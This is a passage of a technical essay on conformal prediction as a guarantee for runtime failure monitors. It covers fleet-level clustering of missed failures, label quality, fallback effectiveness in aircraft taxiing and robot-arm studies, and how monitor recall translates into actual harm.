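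Pooling similar classes requires less data from each class than calibrating them separately, but the guarantee for each class is weaker. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and gives each group a shared threshold. In its experiments with 100 to 1,000 classes, this often came closer to the target in each class than separate calibration did when data were limited. But a class with too few examples to be grouped gets a threshold based on all the data. If engineers applied this method to kinds of failure, the rarest kinds would get that threshold, which guarantees only average recall across all failures.

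In *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) give more weight to calibration examples close to the system's current state and calibrate safe and failing runs separately. They argue that an average guarantee could allow "catastrophic errors for a small proportion of system states". Their approximate guarantee applies within a neighbourhood of the current state, and the neighbourhood has to contain enough examples. They could simulate their systems, which include a drone flying between buildings, so they were able to use 50,000 to 200,000 calibration examples. A team with 50 recorded failures would have very few near any given state.

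### How medical researchers misread the guarantee

Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* collects misreadings of conformal prediction from papers about medical uses of AI. One is that it provides uncertainty estimates for individual patients. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that recommends it as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman replies that no truly personal guarantee exists, only relaxed versions of one.

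The method uses information about the individual, and Hullman explains to a commenter that people confuse this with a guarantee that holds for each individual. A runway monitor likewise computes its score from one particular image, but the 95% recall guarantee applies to failures in general. Another commenter notes that a screening rule may catch most cases of a disease in a population without justifying a biopsy for a particular patient.

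Hullman also criticises sceptics who dismiss conformal prediction as unreliable for subsets of patients, as though only the basic version existed. Calibrating separately for each class or group does give guarantees for them, but it needs more data, as described above.

### One driver and a whole fleet

A recall bound limits the probability of missing each failure but not how much misses cluster, so Luo and colleagues think it reassures an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet.

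Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous situations in a month and the monitor has a 5% chance of missing each one. The expected number of misses is five, whether or not the misses are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more is only 2.8%. At the other extreme, all 100 situations might arise in the same fog, and the monitor would either catch them all or miss them all. Each driver's risk is unchanged, but the company now faces a 5% chance of 100 missed warnings.

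The 5% applies to a dangerous situation drawn at random from all those the fleet meets, so it may not hold for an individual driver. If her daily route includes a junction where the monitor works badly, her own risk is higher.

Some clustering comes from the calibration itself, because every case uses the same threshold, as Marques (2023) points out in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. The beta distribution of recall implies that the correlation between any two misses is $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration failures. With 19 calibration failures, this correlation raises the standard deviation of the fleet's monthly misses from 2.2 to 5.2.

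More calibration data reduce this part of the problem. Marques calculates that 29 calibration examples are enough to give a 95% probability that long-run coverage is within 5 percentage points of a 95% target. Getting within 1 point takes 1,806 examples. Ramos and colleagues add that clusters among the calibration examples would change these figures.

A larger calibration set does not prevent clustered misses when fog affects many cars at once. Luo and colleagues regard such correlation as a property of the world that no warning system can remove, and they suggest that companies could reduce their exposure with insurance. Insurance can spread the financial cost but does not prevent the injuries, and an insurer that covers the whole fleet would still face many claims at once.

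### What reshuffled data can show

Luo and colleagues also argue that users need not worry much about clustered misses in practice, as long as the situations are not highly correlated. The variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits of the Lyft driving data was always below 0.003, so they conclude that miss rates stay close to the target, without some batches having no misses and others having catastrophically many.

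These variances look small partly because they are in squared units. At a 2% target, a variance of 0.00096 is a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, larger than the target. The table compares the reported variances with those that chance alone would produce, assuming 50 failures for calibration and 50 for testing in each split.

| Target miss rate | Reported variance | Standard deviation | Variance expected by chance |
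|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 points | 0.0008 |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 points | 0.0015 |
| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 points | 0.0022 |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 points | 0.0029 |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 points | 0.0035 |

The reported variances are about what chance predicts, but they are not evidence that misses on the road are independent. Luo and colleagues shuffled the pooled data before each split, so the number of misses depends only on how the ranks fall between the two halves. Without ties, the target and the sizes of the halves determine the distribution of that number, as Marques's theorem implies. The expected variance would have been the same even if every failure in the pool had come from the same foggy night.

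The spread across splits helps find programming errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing the average coverage over many splits with its theoretical distribution, because a mismatch probably means the software is wrong.

Taking only one trajectory from each scene removed much of the dependence, so the data cannot be used to check whether the monitor tends to miss several dangerous moments in a row. Shuffling then separated any scenes that shared a road or a day.

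A fleet operator could test for clustering in its own records by keeping the threshold fixed and counting misses by day, city or vehicle. If a monitor misses 5% of failures independently, only about 2% of days with five failures should have two or more misses. A much higher share would show that misses cluster by day. The operator would need a way to find the failures that set off no alarm.

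## Whether high recall makes the whole system safe

A fleet operator worries about missed failures because they may lead to crashes, but a recall bound limits only the misses. High recall prevents harm only if the labels mark the situations that end badly, the bound counts failures in the units the operator cares about, and the fallback works once the alarm sounds. The system's failures must also remain like those in the calibration set, even though the monitor now intervenes.

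### What the labels mark as failures

The runway labels came from a neural network's approximation of the positions that lead off the runway within ten seconds, so any error in that network passes into the recall bound. Suppose the network leaves out 2% of the truly dangerous positions and the monitor stays silent for all of them. If every labelled failure is real and the monitor catches 99.5% of those, its true recall is

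$$0.98 \times 0.995 = 97.5\%.$$

The true miss rate is then 2.5%, five times the 0.5% in the guarantee.

Simulating a run from each of a million positions would avoid the approximation, but the researchers estimate that this would take about 70 days, at six seconds per run. Simulating runs from 1,000 randomly chosen positions would take 100 minutes and show roughly how often the labels are wrong.

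Chakraborty and colleagues labelled a position as a failure if the error in TaxiNet's position estimate was above a cut-off, but none of the cut-offs they tried matched the real failures well. They also trained five versions of TaxiNet and labelled a position as a failure if the versions disagreed, but the five agreed on a wrong answer in some positions and disagreed in some harmless ones. A monitor calibrated on such labels could have a valid 99.5% recall bound and still miss many departures from the runway.

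Another substitute is to flag any input that looks unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of an image classifier's errors an ideal monitor of this kind would catch, one that flags every image from outside the training distribution and no others. In the easiest case, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object for which the classifier had no label, so it got all of them wrong. Even then, the monitor's median recall was below 93%, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. Recall was lower still when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

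Such a monitor also raises needless alarms. One classifier was right about 94% of the time on ordinary images and 80% of the time after a moderate increase in brightness. If the monitor flagged all the brightened images, four out of five alarms would be false. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) makes the same point about vehicles and other physical systems, and recommends predicting safety violations directly, as the monitor for simulated cars does.

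### Images, runs and incidents

The runway bound applies to an image taken from a randomly sampled position, but a taxiing aircraft passes through a sequence of positions. If it starts somewhere safe and conditions stay the same, it enters the dangerous set at the edge, ten seconds before it leaves the runway. Because the monitor's mistakes clustered near that edge, it could catch far fewer than 99.5% of the first dangerous images aircraft capture, although later images give it more chances.

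Recall per image and recall per run can differ even without this effect, because runs with longer periods of danger contribute more images. Suppose the system processes 25 images per second and 100 runs end in failure. The danger lasts ten seconds (250 images) in 96 of these runs and one second (25 images) in the other four. A monitor that flags all of these images in the 96 runs and none in the other four misses 100 of 24,100 images. Its recall is 99.6% per image but 96% per run.

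A run can also count as caught in more than one sense. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a sequence as covered only if the prediction set contains the true label at every step. With ten steps and 95% coverage at each, the whole sequence is covered 60% of the time if errors are independent, but coverage could be as low as 50% if they are not. A monitor may need only one alarm to catch a run, so its chance of success can rise with the run's length. *FailureSpot* (2026), which detects failures in robots that follow written instructions, labels both a run's final outcome and each moment within it, and reports how well the detector ranks both.

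Operators may care about how many incidents the monitor catches, and one incident can cause many failed runs. Suppose a faulty camera causes 91 failed runs before anyone repairs it, and nine unrelated faults cause one failed run each. If the monitor catches all 91 and four of the other nine, it has 95% recall per run but catches only five of the ten incidents.

Calibrating on runs rather than individual images solves this problem, but a 99.5% recall target then requires at least 199 failed runs, no matter how many images they contain.

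### Whether the fallback works

For TaxiNet, the fallback was much less effective than the monitor. Chakraborty and colleagues report that slowing the aircraft after each flagged image cut the share of unsafe starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. With the monitor's 99.5% recall, a fallback that worked after every alarm would have cut that share to about 0.13%.

A rough calculation shows why the fallback left so many failures. The aircraft starts at 5 metres per second and loses 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. With the monitor and fallback running, the system processed 25 images per second, so even if the monitor flags every image, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. At full speed it would cover the same 50 metres in 10 seconds. An aircraft that gets its first alarm less than 10 seconds before it would leave the runway at full speed can't stop in time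 if it stays on the same path. Slowing can still help because the steering command sets how quickly the aircraft turns, so a slower aircraft makes a tighter turn.

A slower aircraft also takes longer to reach the edge. If the 14.83% figure uses the same ten-second window as the original labels, it may count as safe some aircraft that cross the edge after the window ends.

Another fallback replaces the camera's position estimate with a noisy GPS reading as soon as the detector flags an image. This also made the unsafe set much smaller, but it requires a second sensor that keeps working when camera images cause TaxiNet to make errors.

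Robot arms have a similar problem with late alarms. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points during each run, then restarted it many times from each point. In some restarts the robot carried on, and in others it first froze, released any object it was holding and backed away. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

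One robot program failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point that was recoverable if the robot carried on, and 34 had one if it could also use the scripted manoeuvre. In the other 32, neither response was good enough at any saved point. Where the manoeuvre could help, the last chance to use it typically came at step 64 of 220. One of the monitors raised an alarm in 88% of the failed runs, but at step 133 on average, so many of its alarms probably came too late.

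Intervening can also make things worse. After the researchers weakened the program by adding noise to its movements, the manoeuvre reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable point from 51 to 41 out of 87.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and restarting the robot after an alarm saves time overall. The monitor that caught 88% of failures could flag no more than 1.01% of successful runs for stopping to save time, but it flagged 7.25%. On the two main sets of tests, they did not show that any of their monitors saved time compared with never intervening.

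That result depends on how much harm a failure does. In every failure in the study, the robot ran out of time, and the calculation includes only time and restarts. If each failure that the monitor stopped early would otherwise have done damage equivalent to one restart, the same formula would allow a false alarm rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. The study is therefore stronger evidence about late alarms than about whether monitors are worth using where failures injure people.

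When the fallback is a person, too many alarms can weaken the response. Lin and Lee cite evidence that overcautious medical monitors cause alarm fatigue and endanger patients. They add that merely refusing to act is a poor fallback when nobody is there to take over.

### Planning the fallback before the alarm

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone show how to turn a bound on misses into a safety guarantee for a whole run. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly predicts where the system will go and plans its next few moves.

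Engineers first choose how large an error in the camera's estimates the controller must tolerate. For a simulated taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues chose 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. The controller then plans moves that are safe for any error within those limits.

At every step, the controller also plans a fallback that doesn't use the camera network. The fallback must end in a recovery region, where the system can stay safe without the camera. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway. The controller makes a normal move only if a safe fallback will still be available afterwards. If the monitor detects that the camera's error is too large, the controller carries out the planned fallback.

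A fallback has to be planned before the failure, as a simulation of a drone crossing a road shows. The drone's fallback was to land. One controller looked for a landing place only after the drone's vision failed, and the drone came down on the road. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone before the road until it had a plan that could reach the far side.

To calibrate the monitor, Sinha and colleagues take one example from each run with a fault, as Feldman and colleagues do with failed runs. Here it is the first moment at which the camera's error exceeds the limits. With $n$ such faults and a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the probability of missing a fault is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(n+1)$, as in Luo and colleagues' Proposition 1. They also prove that the aircraft stays safe unless the monitor misses the first fault. Together, these results give

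$$P(\text{safe for the whole run}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This bound treats every run as though it has a fault. If only one run in ten has a fault and the monitor misses at most 10% of those faults, at most 1% of runs become unsafe.

The method labels failures by the size of the camera's error. This worked badly for TaxiNet, but it works here because the controller can withstand every error within the limits, so a small error can't grow until the aircraft leaves the runway. However, the aircraft also stops for larger errors that would have been harmless.

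In simulations published in 2023, the researchers calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900, with weather that could worsen partway through. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance they tried. When they limited the total miss rate to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

The guarantee needs several assumptions beyond those of a recall bound. Engineers must know how the aircraft moves and the largest disturbance it can meet, and the run must begin where a safe plan exists. The fallback's sensors must always be right. The recovery region must be safe in practice. For example, a stopped aircraft is safe only if nothing else is using that part of the runway.

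### When alarms change the data

A working monitor changes the situations the system encounters. In the runway study, Chakraborty and colleagues calculated the labels for an aircraft moving at a constant 5 metres per second. After a series of alarms, the aircraft may be moving at 3 metres per second, and a position that led off the runway at the original speed may now be safe. Both the mix of images and their correct labels have changed, so failures from the unmonitored aircraft may no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

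Sinha and colleagues account for such changes by subtracting from their bound the total variation distance between the distributions of faults during calibration and in use. To make this distance zero, they collect calibration runs using the controller they will deploy and a supervisor that has access to the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault.

This works because the monitor affects a run only once it raises an alarm. If it misses a fault, it hasn't yet raised an alarm, so the run has gone exactly as it would have under the supervisor. The argument doesn't apply to TaxiNet's slowing fallback, because there the run continues after the first alarm and the change in speed can cause a later failure.

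A more general method changes the threshold in small steps and collects new data after each one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, developed it for predictions that influence what they predict, such as a bank's forecasts of who will default on a loan. The bank starts with the most cautious threshold. Before relaxing it, the bank requires

$$\text{measured loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau \times \text{change in threshold} \le \alpha.$$

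The last term allows for changes in the data caused by the new threshold. Suppose a monitor has a 5% target, a measured miss rate of 2% at the new threshold and a sampling margin of 1 percentage point. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the engineer can raise the threshold by at most 0.04, which uses up the remaining 2 points.

With high probability, every threshold used along the way then meets the target. But the proof assumes that the data change by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the threshold, and that $\tau$ is larger than this amount. The amount is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ from knowledge of the problem. In practice, a monitor at its most cautious threshold switches to the fallback every time, so engineers would need a simulator to find out which runs would have failed without it.

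### When attackers corrupt the monitor's inputs

The fallback-safe method assumes that some measurements are always right. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies what happens without this assumption. Runtime assurance pairs an unverified controller with a verified fallback and a monitor that switches between them. Al-Eryani's example is a mobile phone network, where some of the monitor's readings come from users' handsets.

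The general result is that such a monitor can guarantee safety only if the readings are enough to tell whether the system is safe even if an attacker controls some of them. Otherwise a safe run and an unsafe run can produce identical readings, and every monitor must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one. A recall bound calibrated on readings that no attacker has altered doesn't protect against this. More calibration data wouldn't help, but adding measurements that attackers can't influence would.

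A system can be unsafe even with accurate readings. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, the monitor received correct information and switched to the fallback when it should have, but the fallback couldn't handle the heaviest load.

### From misses to harm

An operator can combine these links in one formula. Let $F$ be the number of failures that would occur without a monitor, $m$ the miss rate, and $b$ the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm, including when the alarm comes too late. The expected number of harmful failures is then

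$$F \times \big[\,m + (1-m)\,b\,\big].$$

The recall theorem bounds only $m$, and the bound holds only if the labels, the unit and the conditions match those in use. The table uses invented numbers for a million runs to show how much each factor can matter.

| | Failures without a monitor | Miss rate | Fallback fails after an alarm | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 145 |
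| Perfect recall | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 100 |
| Better fallback | 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 69 |
| Half as many failures | 500 | 5% | 10% | 72.5 |

In this example, improving the fallback or the controller prevents more harm than eliminating misses. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the set of unsafe starting states by 20% when they retrained TaxiNet on recorded failures.

Even a low miss rate adds up over many failures. If the miss rate is 0.5% and the system meets 200 independent failures, the probability of at least one miss is

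$$1 - 0.995^{200} = 63\%.$$

Reducing that probability to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.026%. Targeting that miss rate requires at least 3,899 calibration failures under the rank rule.

The 63% assumes a miss rate of exactly 0.5%. Suppose instead that an engineer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 199 calibration failures. The monitor then catches all of the next 200 failures only if the lowest of the 399 scores belongs to the calibration set. The probability of that is 199/399, so the chance of at least one miss is about 50%. The expected number of misses is one in both cases, but the uncertain threshold makes misses more likely to occur together.

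The formula also leaves out harm from unnecessary fallbacks, such as a car that brakes suddenly in fast traffic. In a million situations that include 100 failures, raising recall from 95% to 99.5% catches 4.5 more failures on average. In the earlier bell-curve example, it also raises the false alarm rate from 8.8% to 33.6%, which adds about 248,000 unnecessary fallbacks. If one in 50,000 of those causes an accident, the stricter target leads to about five extra accidents, which cancels the benefit even if the fallback works after every true alarm.
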